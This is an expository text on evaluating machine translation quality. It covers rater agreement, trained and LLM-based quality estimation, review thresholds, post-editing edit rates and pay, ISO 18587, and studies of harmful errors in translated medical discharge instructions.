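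In a small trial of the older method, two judges' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 15.9 points on the scale from 0 to 100. When a judge unknowingly scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 5.9 points. Clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with a description for each level reduced the difference between judges to 13.4 points.

A larger trial varied how many translations judges saw at once. Showing three instead of one reduced the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the difference between judges from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but judges did not become more consistent with themselves. WMT (2026) nevertheless chose contrastive scores as that year's standard for measuring evaluation software.

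The pump maker has only one translation to judge, but it could apply the idea by getting a second one from another translation engine. If the two versions differ on whether the mechanic should open or close a valve, the evaluator knows to check that instruction.

Judges can also start from marks already made by another person or by software. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* describes two such experiments. Parker Riley and colleagues had people revise MQM marks made by software, which revealed missed errors and reduced the time needed by up to 12%. In an experiment by Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Mrinmaya Sachan, judges marked 1.6 errors per segment with software suggestions and 0.5 without. Skipping segments in which the software found no errors also cut the budget by 24%.

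Some of those extra marks may come from judges who accepted suggestions without much thought. Skipping clean segments is riskier, because nobody will see the errors the software missed.

### Whether disagreement comes from language itself

A common measure of rater agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the judges' disagreement with what chance would produce:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

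An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an October 2026 study from Apple, agreement between human judges fell below that threshold in nearly every setting. The data included 70 language pairs marked with MQM and 14 marked with Error Span Annotation. The researchers admit that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such subjective work.

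Lommel and colleagues consider low agreement on single sentences normal. They argue that readers interpret a text's intended meaning according to their own background, and that most sentences allow more than one interpretation. Two competent linguists will therefore mark the same sentence differently, although trained linguists tend to agree about larger samples. They conclude that automatic scoring of single sentences makes no sense, whatever the method.

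Language is probably not the main cause of disagreement between judges, because better judges and clearer instructions make a real difference. In the Russian study, more careful judges found five times as many errors with the same method and the same sentences. In the Japanese study, judges scored the same text differently the second time, and clearer instructions brought different judges closer together. In the Apple study, agreement for Hindi and Thai was close to zero or below. One language model's marks matched one round of human marks much better than the other, which suggests that one round was unreliable.

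Some disagreement remains even when judges have training and time. When three in-house evaluators marked the same Russian translations, on average 59% of the errors one evaluator marked were also marked by another. This figure is slightly high, because the calculation counts any segment in which the first of the pair found no errors as full agreement. Differences in interpretation may well explain much of the disagreement.

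Larger samples even out random differences between judges, but not differences in strictness. The six professionals who marked German translations for Freitag and colleagues each covered about 7,000 segments, and the strictest still gave 45% more penalty points than the mildest. The pump manual in the earlier example had 4.5 points per 1,000 words and passed the legal tolerance of 5. If an average judge had given that score, the mildest of the six would have given about 3.8 and the strictest about 5.5, which would fail. A firm can reduce these differences by having all its judges mark the same few pages and comparing their totals.

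Larger samples don't help with a critical error either, because one such error is enough to fail a text. People can agree about single segments when an error is obvious and the instructions say how to treat it, though Lommel and colleagues are right that a firm shouldn't judge a translator by one sentence. For Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of the translations in the Apple study were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and the instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. The human judges' alpha was above 0.90. Judges should find it at least as easy to agree on whether a warning reads "open" or "close".

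### Trained quality estimation

COMET, a widely used family of software judges, is trained on past human ratings. Its developers start with a neural network that can already represent text in many languages as lists of numbers. They give it a source sentence, a machine translation and a human reference translation, then adjust it to predict the score people gave the machine translation. After training, it can score translations that nobody has rated.

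Most buyers have no reference translation, because with one they would not need machine translation. CometKiwi, in the COMET family, compares the translation only with the source text, which makes it a quality estimation system. xCOMET also highlights the words it predicts are wrong and grades the severity of each error.

These systems depend on the ratings in their training data. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the standard 2022 version of COMET learned from WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2019. Freitag and colleagues found ratings of this kind unreliable in the 2020 data, but most automatic metrics in the same study agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own raters did. Training on very many ratings may cancel out some of the raters' individual mistakes.

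A score of 0.82 from such a system is a prediction of how people would have rated the translation. It comes without an explanation, and it may be inaccurate for languages or subjects missing from the training data. For example, a system trained mostly on news may not be able to judge a pump maker's Korean manual.

### Language models that mark errors

A language model can judge translations without any training on human ratings. GEMBA-MQM, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, is the model for many later methods. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, describe the procedure:

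1. A prompt gives the language model the MQM instructions and three worked examples.
2. The prompt adds the source text and the translation, without a reference.
3. The model lists the errors and grades each one as critical, major or minor.
4. An ordinary program adds up the penalty points.

The last step, turning marks into a score, doesn't need a language model. Zhan and colleagues tried letting the model do this with its own marks, as a later variant called GEMBA-ESA does, and the results did not improve. A fixed formula also lets a buyer check the arithmetic.

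Zhan and colleagues used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to evaluate translations. The models marked errors in translations that people had found faultless and produced too much reasoning on easy segments. Training them on artificial examples of how a human evaluator works cut their reasoning by a factor of about 35 and improved their agreement with people.

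The smallest model tested, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ranked systems much better when it had a reference translation than when it had only the source text, presumably because it was too weak in the source language. This is a serious weakness for a buyer who has no reference.

Newer small models seem to do better. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce scores, error marks and corrections in one step. The models' rankings of translation systems were closer to human rankings than those of older neural metrics were. The organisers of the 2026 WMT competition seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites their findings under a title that includes the words "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". A firm can run such a model on its own computers,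 so it can check a confidential contract without sending it to anyone.

### Ranking systems and scoring segments

Software judges are at their best when they rank whole translation systems. WMT measures this with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

> SPA = average of (1 − |p(human) − p(software)|) over all pairs of systems

For each pair of systems, p(human) is a statistical measure of how strongly the human scores support the claim that one system is better than the other, and p(software) is the same measure for the software's scores. The software gets full marks if the two measures match for every pair. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model that Zhan and colleagues analysed in detail, averaged 83.4% on the 2024 data. In the 2025 competition, judges built on large language models ranked highest at this task.

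They did worse with individual segments, where Lavie and colleagues report that three simple baseline metrics beat them. One of these, chrF, counts the strings of characters that a translation shares with a human reference. The organisers were surprised and called for more analysis. The result doesn't help the pump maker much, because all three metrics need a reference.

Segment results can also look better than they are. On the 2024 test, software had to rank two translations of the same segment as people did, or call them equal. DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.1% of the time, but two far weaker models scored 51.5%. For English to Spanish, all four models scored exactly 68.0%. Such different models are unlikely to get identical results through skill, so much of the score probably comes from how the test treats ties.

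The Apple study compared how well software agrees with human judges to how well the judges agree with each other, using 44 combinations of language pair and subject area from the 2025 competition. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the judges significantly better than they agreed with each other in eight combinations, and significantly worse in 20. Where it did better, the judges often agreed with each other so little that the result doesn't prove the software is reliable.

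### Finding the errors

For a release decision, it matters more whether software can find the errors. Researchers usually measure this with F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's marks that match a person's) with recall (the share of the person's marks that the software found):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The first three rows of this table come from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, which takes the third row from the WMT25 findings. The last row comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, which compared software with professional linguists on 225 translated test items in nine languages.

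| Translations | What counts as a match | People against people | Software against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 | Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| WMT 2025 | Any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| WMT 2025, best competition entries | The same characters | 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Test items, 2026 | At least 80% overlap | Not measured | 0.55 (GPT-5.2), 0.28 (xCOMET) |

The rows use different rules, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Where researchers measured both, people agreed with each other more than software agreed with them, but even the agreement between people was not very high.

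The choice of model makes a large difference. On the test items, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 0.15. Even GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors the linguists marked. Some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion, since only one linguist marked each language.

On the Russian translations, xCOMET found 33% of the professionals' errors, and GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o found 44%. Both did worse than the in-house evaluators, who found 52%, but better than the WMT raters, who worked at 34 seconds per segment and found 21%. If the pump maker's only option for human checking is a hurried one, software may find more errors.

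None of these figures measures how many critical errors software would find in a pump manual. WMT's raters usually mark errors only as major or minor. In the 2023 data, agreement on major errors had an F1 of 0.45 between people, and 0.31 to 0.43 between people and the four models in the Apple study. For omissions, which can remove a whole warning, the F1 was 0.36 between people and 0.06 to 0.30 between people and the models. Lavie and colleagues add that software judges can score fluent text too highly when it has little to do with the source.

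The Apple study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, mostly with reasoning switched off, and stronger models are now available. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere chose GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its own translation model because xCOMET and a similar trained metric no longer matched human ratings well. Buyers should therefore test their chosen model on errors from their own texts.

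### Judges that share the translator's mistakes

Software can overrate translations that were chosen to score well. Some translation systems produce several versions of a sentence and keep the one that quality estimation software, such as CometKiwi, scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may be biased towards these translation systems. A firm that uses CometKiwi to select a translation shouldn't also use it to decide whether the translation is good enough.

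Using the same language model as translator and judge raises a similar problem. Lommel and colleagues argue that a model that misses factual errors when translating will also miss them when judging. They offer no measurements, and the argument is stronger for some errors than others. A model that confuses two Danish words for valves will probably confuse them again when it checks the translation, but it could well detect a missing "not" on a second reading.

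A judge from another company is safer, but models from different companies can have the same weakness. In the Apple study's Egyptian Arabic test, the four models, each from a different developer, all gave high scores to accurate translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. Their instructions, like those of the human judges, required a score of zero. The researchers suspect that the models favour the variety that is more common in their training data. Besides writing a requirement into the prompt, the buyer therefore has to give the software a few translations that break the requirement and check whether it marks them down.

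### The effect of text length

A firm might give a language model a whole manual at once so that the model can check whether terms are consistent. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that this can make the model miss errors. They gave GPT-4o and two Claude models the same translations as short segments, as whole documents and as groups of five documents. The models marked fewer errors when given longer texts, and GPT-4o and the smaller Claude model also ranked translation systems less accurately.

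The length of the answers may explain part of this. One Claude model's answers averaged about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) when it checked whole documents, but added up to about 1,000 when it checked the same documents piece by piece. Chatbots rarely give answers that long, so the models may have learned to stop early.

Domhan and Zhu had more success when they showed the model the whole document but asked it to judge one sentence at a time. The number of errors then stayed much steadier, and the model could still use the context. One dangerous gap is that the method cannot penalise the omission of an entire sentence, because it goes through the sentences of the translation. A firm could catch such omissions by also checking where each source sentence appears in the translation.

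The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with long texts. The pump maker can check this by submitting one chapter whole and then in pieces, and comparing the error counts. Many trained metrics have a stricter limit, because their networks accept only about 512 tokens at a time.

### Sending doubtful segments to people

Software can check every segment and send only the doubtful ones to people. Suppose the pump maker has 10,000 machine-translated segments, 200 of which contain a critical error, and the software flags 80% of those 200 and 10% of the rest.

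| | Critical error | No critical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so people review them | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Released without review | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

People review 1,140 segments instead of 10,000. If they notice and correct every critical error in them, which real editors don't always do, 40 critical errors remain among the 8,860 released segments. The critical error rate falls from 2% to 0.45%.

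Only about one flagged segment in seven contains a critical error, which may annoy reviewers. But they would find 160 critical errors in the 1,140 flagged segments, compared with only about 23 in the same number of segments chosen at random.

A rate of 0.45% may still not be good enough. If the segments make up 50 chapters of 200 each, the 40 remaining errors average 0.8 per chapter. If they are spread at random, about 55% of the chapters contain at least one. Those chapters should fail under a rule that a single critical error fails a text, even though the software and the reviewers have removed four fifths of the critical errors.

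### Moving the threshold

Quality estimation software usually gives each segment a score, and the firm sets the threshold below which a person reviews the segment. Raising this threshold catches more critical errors but also flags more good segments. The following figures are invented but show a typical pattern.

| Critical errors flagged | Other segments flagged | Segments to review | Critical errors released | Rate among released segments |
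|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 414 | 80 | 0.83% |
| 80% | 10% | 1,140 | 40 | 0.45% |
| 90% | 25% | 2,630 | 20 | 0.27% |
| 95% | 45% | 4,600 | 10 | 0.19% |
| 99% | 75% | 7,548 | 2 | 0.08% |

Each further error takes more reviewing to find. Going from 60% to 80% means reviewing 726 more segments to catch 40 more critical errors, or about 18 segments per error. Going from 80% to 90% takes about 75 segments per error, and the next step takes 197.

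The firm can choose a threshold by adding the cost of review to the expected cost of the errors that remain:

> total cost = segments reviewed × cost per review + critical errors released × cost per error

Suppose a review costs €1 per segment. If a released critical error costs €30 on average, perhaps for a call to customer service, the cheapest option in the table is to flag 80% of critical errors, at €2,340. If an error costs €100, flagging 90% is cheapest, at €4,630. At €10,000 per error, the two errors left in the last row would alone cost €20,000, so the firm should have people review all 10,000 segments for €10,000.

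Nobody can put an exact price on an injured hand. Before choosing the threshold, a firm should know that settling for 80% to save money means deciding, in effect, that preventing another critical error is not worth the cost of reviewing 75 segments.

All these calculations also depend on the 80%, which the firm has to measure. It could have careful evaluators mark 2,500 random segments, which at a rate of 2% would contain about 50 critical errors. If the software flagged 40 of them, the true share it catches could be from about 69% to 91%, and the number of critical errors released could be from 18 to 62. Inserting artificial errors into good translations would be cheaper, but software tends to find those more easily than real ones. The firm should also keep reviewing some of the segments that the software passes, because otherwise it will only hear about missed errors from customers.

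Using a single threshold for the whole manual is probably a mistake. Suppose 1,000 of the segments are about pressure and electricity, and 20 of these contain a critical error. With the original threshold, people would review 114 of the 1,000 segments and miss four critical errors. Reviewing the other 886 segments would cost about €220 for each additional error found. That would be a waste in the chapter on storage, but it is worth paying to catch an error that could lead a mechanic to open a valve under pressure.

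## Learning from post-editors' corrections

People who correct machine output leave a record of the machine's version, the corrected version and, if the editing software logs them, their editing time and keystrokes. The pump maker can collect this record from every chapter its post-editors work on, without paying evaluators to mark errors.

In 2001 Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort in post-editing. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the deleting, inserting and reordering of words. Cognitive effort is the thinking involved, which researchers can measure only indirectly, for example from pauses in typing. An editor who spends ten minutes comparing a table of pressure values with the Danish original and finds nothing wrong has spent time and thought but no technical effort.

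The record can also have gaps. Arnejšek and Unk explain that when translators at the European Commission's Slovene department call up a whole machine-translated sentence and edit it, the file shows that it came from a machine. But if they accept a suggested phrase while typing or look up a single expression in the machine's output, the file doesn't record this.

### The edit rate

The usual measure of technical effort is the edit rate, often abbreviated HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate):

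> edit rate = (insertions + deletions + replacements + moves) ÷ words in the corrected text

Software looks for the smallest number of edits that turns the machine translation into the corrected version. It therefore doesn't count anything the editor typed and then deleted.

Suppose a post-editor corrects the four marked errors in the cough syrup leaflet by restoring the original wording, which has 37 words. The penalty points in this table use MQM's default multipliers, and the count ignores punctuation and capital letters.

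| Correction | Edits | Penalty points removed |
|---|---|---|
| "teaspoons" becomes "ml" | 1 | 25 |
| "Do not" goes back in | 2 | 25 |
| "mixture" becomes "syrup" | 1 | 1 |
| The wordy last sentence becomes short | 10 | 1 |

The edit rate is 14 ÷ 37, or 0.38. The two critical errors account for 50 of the 52 penalty points but only three of the 14 edits. If the editor had corrected only the two minor errors, the edit rate would still be 0.31, even though patients would take five times the dose.

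The mismatch grows with the length of the text. If the only fault in a 500-word leaflet is a missing "do not", correcting it gives an edit rate of 2 ÷ 500, or 0.004. If an editor changes 75 words on a harmless 250-word page about the firm's history, the edit rate is 0.3. A manager who sorted texts by edit rate would put the leaflet among those that seem safe to publish unedited.

### Few edits, many severe errors

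Production data show the same problem. In the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026), Mara Nunziatini and Mercedes Speroni of the translation company Welocalize compared five ways of translating 71,262 segments from English into ten languages. In two of them, a language model corrected an existing translation using style guides and approved examples. Professional translators then marked the errors in a sample of 6,618 segments.

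| Method | Edit rate | Share of all major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Welocalize's production setup, with language-model correction | 0.11 | 21.7% |
| Google Translate with language-model correction | 0.12 | 13.7% |
| Language model translating directly | 0.20 | 19.7% |
| Google Translate | 0.21 | 20.1% |
| DeepL | 0.22 | 25.0% |

The production setup had about half the edit rate of Google Translate but slightly more severe errors. The setup is the company's own, so the company is unlikely to have wanted the finding about severity.

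The text the language model started from is probably part of the explanation. The production setup reuses stored translations of identical or similar sentences where it can. Stored translations of similar but not identical sentences accounted for 19% of its segments but 33% of the severe errors. Such a translation may, for example, give the pressure for last year's pump. Nunziatini and Speroni suspect that the model tends to preserve these faults, though they did not test this separately.

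Another 36% of the segments had stored translations of identical sentences, which the model did not change. If these needed no edits, the edit rate for the remaining segments was about 0.17 (0.11 ÷ 0.64), above the overall average of 0.11.

Korean had relatively few errors in total, but an unusually large share of them were major or critical. Spanish had many errors, but a smaller share were severe. If the pump maker looked only at the amount of correction, it would probably worry about Spanish when it should worry more about Korean.

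### Whether post-editing saves time

Time records can show whether a machine's first version helps at all. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed logs from the agency TranslateMedia from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. The logs covered 879 freelance linguists and 11 language pairs, with 66 million words translated by people and 24 million post-edited from neural machine translation. Most of the texts were marketing, and a second linguist revised every job.

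Post-editing was 66% faster on average. It ranged from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish, even though the Swedish post-editors had worked through a million words.

Averages can also mislead within one language. For English to Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster than translation from scratch, but the figure depended on some extremely fast jobs. One editor had supposedly processed 9,721 words an hour while changing nearly a fifth of the text, which is hardly possible. Without such outliers, the remaining 89% of Polish post-editing jobs were 4% slower on average.

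The study was observational. Project managers decided which texts to post-edit, and they tended to pick well-structured, repetitive ones, so some of the gain may come from easier texts. The software also removed any pause of more than two minutes from the log. If an editor spent three minutes checking the safe dose of a medicine in a reference book and found it was right, the log would show neither the time spent nor an edit.

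Time savings at the Commission seem to vary a lot between translators. Terribile cites a 2020 study by Macken, Prou and Tezcan of 20 linguists there. The linguists averaged between 450 and 720 words an hour when translating from scratch, and between 410 and 910 when post-editing.

In a study also in the EAMT proceedings, Michel Simard and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council analysed 31 months of translation logs from the Parliament of Canada. The logs ran to December 2025 and covered 25 million words. Translators could insert output from a translation engine trained on parliamentary texts, or ignore it. They used it for 16% of the text in the first month and 60% in the last.

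This growth came mostly from people who switched completely. In the last six months, 41% of translators used the engine for more than 80% of their work, while 44% used it for less than 20%. The logs could not detect text pasted in from other tools such as DeepL, which some of the second group may have used. They also could not measure speed reliably, so they don't show whether the regular users were faster.

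### Choosing engines and releasing raw output

A firm can use corrections to choose between translation systems, provided that the same people edit comparable texts from each. *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of post-edited health care documents translated from English into Spanish by four systems, does not meet this condition. Each document went through only one system. One linguist edited the output of DeepL and ModernMT, and another edited the output of Language Weaver and an OpenAI system. If the OpenAI documents needed fewer edits than the DeepL ones, the reason could be the system, the document or the linguist.

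The pump maker should therefore give each editor some pages from each engine and compare each engine's output with an edited version of that same output. An edited text keeps much of the wording it started from, so a second engine's output would look worse against it simply for using other words.

Next, the firm can look for kinds of content that need little editing. Suppose editors changed nothing in 97% of the segments in its spare-parts lists. The firm might then release the lists as raw machine translation, but it still needs to know how harmful the errors in the other 3% are and whether the editors missed any. Before the firm stops editing the lists, careful evaluators should check a random sample against the Danish source.

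Once the lists go out unedited, the firm can no longer judge their quality from corrections. It can keep sending every twentieth list to a post-editor and track the edit rate. If the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.12 after the supplier updates the engine, the engine may have got worse, but a new editor or a new style guide could also raise the rate. A falling rate needs checking too, since editors change less when they are in a hurry.

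Some engines learn from post-editors' corrections, as TranslateMedia's did while its post-editors worked. This saves people from correcting the same mistake repeatedly, but a missed mistake does more harm because the engine may learn that too. Arnejšek and Unk traced a repeated misspelling of the Slovene word for "audiovisual" to a single misspelling in an engine's training data.

### Errors that post-editors leave in

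Texts still differ in quality after post-editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) scored specialised texts by error type and severity before and after editing. Two groups, translators and experts in natural language processing (the computing field that deals with human language), edited output from DeepL, Systran and eTranslation. The translators' versions averaged 77.91 and tended to be worse when the machine output was worse. The experts' versions scored higher on average, and eTranslation's poor output did not seem to affect them.

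Subject knowledge may have helped the experts notice wrong statements that sounded plausible. This is a reason to have an engineer check the translators' work on the pump manual, especially if the translation engine is weak.

DeepL had the best raw output in the study, but the versions edited from it scored slightly lower (84.53) than those edited from Systran. The difference is small, but it is a reason to judge an engine by the finished text as well as by its raw output.

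A reviser does not necessarily catch what a post-editor missed. In the TranslateMedia logs, revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the agency set the same quality standard and paid the same rate for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better, or that the revisers may have taken post-editing less seriously and checked it less carefully, but it isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

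The revision speeds are worrying. In a quarter of the post-editing jobs, revisers covered more than 5,540 words an hour. If they also read the source text, they were reading at least 185 words a minute, close to the ordinary reading speed of 200 to 330. That would leave almost no time to compare numbers or check for a missing "not". Some of the fastest times may be logging errors, as in the Polish data, but a firm that pays for revision could check how long it took.

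### Needless edits

Editors can also change too much. *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (Nunziatini and Marg, 2020) describes how Welocalize checks for this. If the edits in one language are unusually heavy compared with other languages in the same project, or with what is normal for that language and subject, someone reads the most heavily edited segments. In one light post-editing job, an editor had rewritten output that was already perfectly understandable. If the edits are unusually light, Welocalize checks whether the editor left errors in. In both cases, it gives the editor feedback and more training.

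This is a sensible use of the edit rate, because the agency uses the number only to decide where to look, and a person then judges the edits. Needless edits cost money and make an engine look worse than it is. They also give the editor more chances to introduce mistakes.

A correct machine translation may still need editing. One of Welocalize's clients wanted its Spanish help texts to address readers formally. The engine had used the informal form, so the editor had to change the verbs in an otherwise fine sentence. If the pump maker asked for a different level of politeness in Korean, its editor might have to change a verb ending in nearly every sentence. The edit rate would then rise sharply, even though the unedited text would not have put any mechanic in danger.

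### Anchoring to the machine's wording

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first version you see. The Canadian logs give an idea of its extent. Simard and colleagues compared the engine's output with the translators' drafts using BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 73.2 when translators had inserted the engine's output and 55.1 when they had not.

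The second figure measures how much a draft resembles the machine's version even when the translator did not insert it. This resemblance may arise because parliamentary language leaves limited choice. The additional 18 points probably come largely from translators keeping wording they would not have chosen themselves. But the two groups were mostly different people, so personal style could explain some of the difference.

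Keeping the machine's wording is harmless if the wording is good. The parliamentary revisers changed 5.89% of the words in drafts that had used the engine and 7.22% in the others, and their software did not tell them which drafts were which. By 2025 most of the monthly differences were no longer statistically significant. So there is no sign that the engine led to worse drafts, but this comparison counts the revisers' edits without grading their seriousness, so correcting a mistaken "not" counts the same as any other one-word change.

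In a keynote abstract in the EAMT proceedings, Antonio Toral, a machine translation researcher at the University of Alicante, proposes reversing post-editing, so that the translator goes first and AI then helps improve the translation. He argues that this would protect the translator's creative role, and considers it best suited to creative texts and smaller languages. It could also make sense for a page of warnings, because a translator who has not yet seen the machine's fluent sentence has to work out what the Danish means. The firm would lose the time saved by post-editing on those pages, but a manual has few of them.

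### What ISO 18587 requires

ISO 18587, the international standard on post-editing, dates from 2017. It sets requirements for full human post-editing and for post-editors' skills, and covers light post-editing only in an informative annex.

According to Nunziatini and Marg's comparison of guidelines, the standard calls for much the same corrections in full post-editing as the Translation Automation User Society's guidelines do. The standard is stricter about style, which must suit the type of text and follow the client's style guidelines.

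Post-editors are instructed to make the result indistinguishable from human translation while using as much of the machine's output as possible. These two aims can conflict. An editor who takes the second seriously will change less of the machine's wording, so part of the anchoring in post-edited texts comes from following instructions.

The standard requires a process for ensuring that the edited text meets the specification, but it does not require a second person to revise the text. If the pump maker wants a reviser for the chapter on pressure, it has to request one.

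A revision of ISO 18587 is under way but was still a draft in November 2026. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for the trade association ATC, had expected publication in October, but the draft was open for public comment from September 11 to November 11. ISO lists the 2017 edition as published and due for revision.

The draft replaces "machine translation output" in the title with "non-human translation output", which also covers language models. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers human post-editing in general instead of only full post-editing. The table of contents in DIN's *Übersetzungsdienstleistungen* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes a clause on evaluating translations and annexes on quality estimation and on deciding whether a text is suitable. If these parts remain after the comments, the standard will connect post-editing with the decisions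 before and after it much better than the 2017 edition does.

### Instructions, deadlines and pay

The edit rate for the same machine output can vary widely with the editor's instructions. If told to do light post-editing, the editor of the cough syrup leaflet might correct only the two critical errors. That would take three edits, and the edited text would have 45 words, so the edit rate would be 0.07 instead of 0.38. A manager who compared the two rates without knowing the instructions would think the engine had improved greatly.

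"Light" and "full" post-editing describe the quality of the finished text, but Nunziatini and Marg report that people often take them to mean the amount of work, so that good Spanish output would need light post-editing and poor Finnish output would need full post-editing. The agency therefore agrees with each client on which types of error are acceptable, and how many. One client with a small budget ordered light post-editing but insisted that product names stay in English, which added edits that the usual instructions would not have required.

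Deadlines also affect the data. Canada's parliamentary debates have to be translated, revised and ready for publication by the next morning. When a sitting runs late, a translator may accept a clumsy sentence that she would have rewritten with more time, which lowers her edit rate and possibly the quality of the text.

Some agencies also use the amount of editing to set post-editors' pay. This is reasonable because software can calculate the figure for every job at almost no cost, and the client, agency and editor can all check it. A flat rate per word, by contrast, would pay an editor the same for Finnish output that needs rewriting as for Spanish output that is nearly finished. Nunziatini and Marg list fair compensation among the things such figures can help determine.

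Terribile objects that the amount of editing is a poor guide to the time it takes. In her data, the correlation between speed and edits to the machine's output was −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In roughly 68% of random pairs of jobs, the one with more edits was slower, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the count also included edits to stored translations, the correlation weakened to −0.19, and the share of pairs fell to about 60%.

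The industry's case was stronger for older systems. Terribile cites two studies of statistical systems that found a close relationship between how fast editors worked and how much they changed, and two studies of neural systems that found a weak or moderate one. A likely reason is that the older systems made obvious mistakes, so editors spent most of their effort typing corrections, whereas with fluent output they spend more of it checking for errors.

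Terribile did not test whether pay changes how people edit, but some pay schemes clearly give editors poor incentives. Suppose an agency paid €0.10 for each edited word. An editor who restored the missing "do not" would earn €0.20, and one who restyled 75 words on the harmless page would earn €7.50. An editor who checked the whole leaflet and rightly changed nothing would not be paid. A low flat rate is also a problem, because an editor can earn more per hour by checking less.

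The pump maker could avoid both problems by paying for the time careful checking takes, and allowing more of it for the chapter on pressure than for the one on storage. It can still use edit rates to compare engines, as long as it records the instructions, deadline and editor for each job. A reviser should also reread some of the pages that have no edits, because errors the editor missed remain in the unchanged text.

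## Checking scores against effects on readers

The pump manual's score of 86.5 sums up one evaluator's marks on 2,000 words. The firm cares more about whether Korean mechanics can service the pump without getting hurt, and it could check this in three ways. A comprehension test checks whether readers can explain what the text means. A task test checks whether they do the right thing, such as releasing the pressure before they open the casing. Records of harm, such as accident reports, show what has gone wrong in real use. The results can differ, because a mechanic may misread an instruction but avoid injury by reading the label on the valve, or may understand the instruction and skip it.

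Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals, which send patients home with discharge instructions about medicines, follow-up visits and danger signs. Researchers there have mostly asked experts how much harm a translation could do, rather than using any of the three tests.

### Harm that experts predict

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of emergency department instructions, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. Translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians compared it with the original. The clinicians judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, and thought 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. One patient was supposed to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning stop taking it,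 until speaking to a doctor, but the Chinese translation said to keep taking it.

The 8% makes the risk look smaller than it was. Among Chinese sentences about medicines, 16% were potentially harmful. The 100 sets of instructions contained 50 potentially harmful Chinese sentences, so up to half the sets could have had at least one.

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle into 148 sections. Professional translators graded versions by a Microsoft neural engine and by other professionals, without knowing which was which. The table shows how many sections and how many whole sets had at least one error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

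| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one of the study's examples of a harmful error, parents were told to check the position of a "test tube" instead of a feeding tube before each feeding. The human translations were also far from perfect, so a hospital that required error-free machine translations would be setting a higher standard than its current translations meet.

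The Chinese figures don't show that machine translation has got worse since 2019, because Martos and colleagues graded sections of 30 to 80 words instead of single sentences, counted delays in care, and had translators instead of clinicians do the grading. A rate of "potentially harmful errors" depends on the judges and definitions as much as a quality score does.

Language models have done better, at least in Spanish. For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues had physicians and medical interpreters grade 100 translations by Claude Sonnet 3.5. One grader flagged one translation over the word for "concussion", but further review found it acceptable. By the rule of three, no unacceptable translations in 100 means a true rate below about 3%. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*,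 Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian and put the potential for harm at 6% or less. Russian was the hardest. According to the review *Beyond translation*, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% of the Russian sentences accurately and Google Translate about 80%. Newer models may well do better than these.

Translation tools with similar average scores can differ in how many potentially harmful errors they make. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared three tools in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The researchers did not consider these differences significant, but the translators who graded the output found five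 potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. The study used only four short texts, so adding another could easily change the number of harmful errors.

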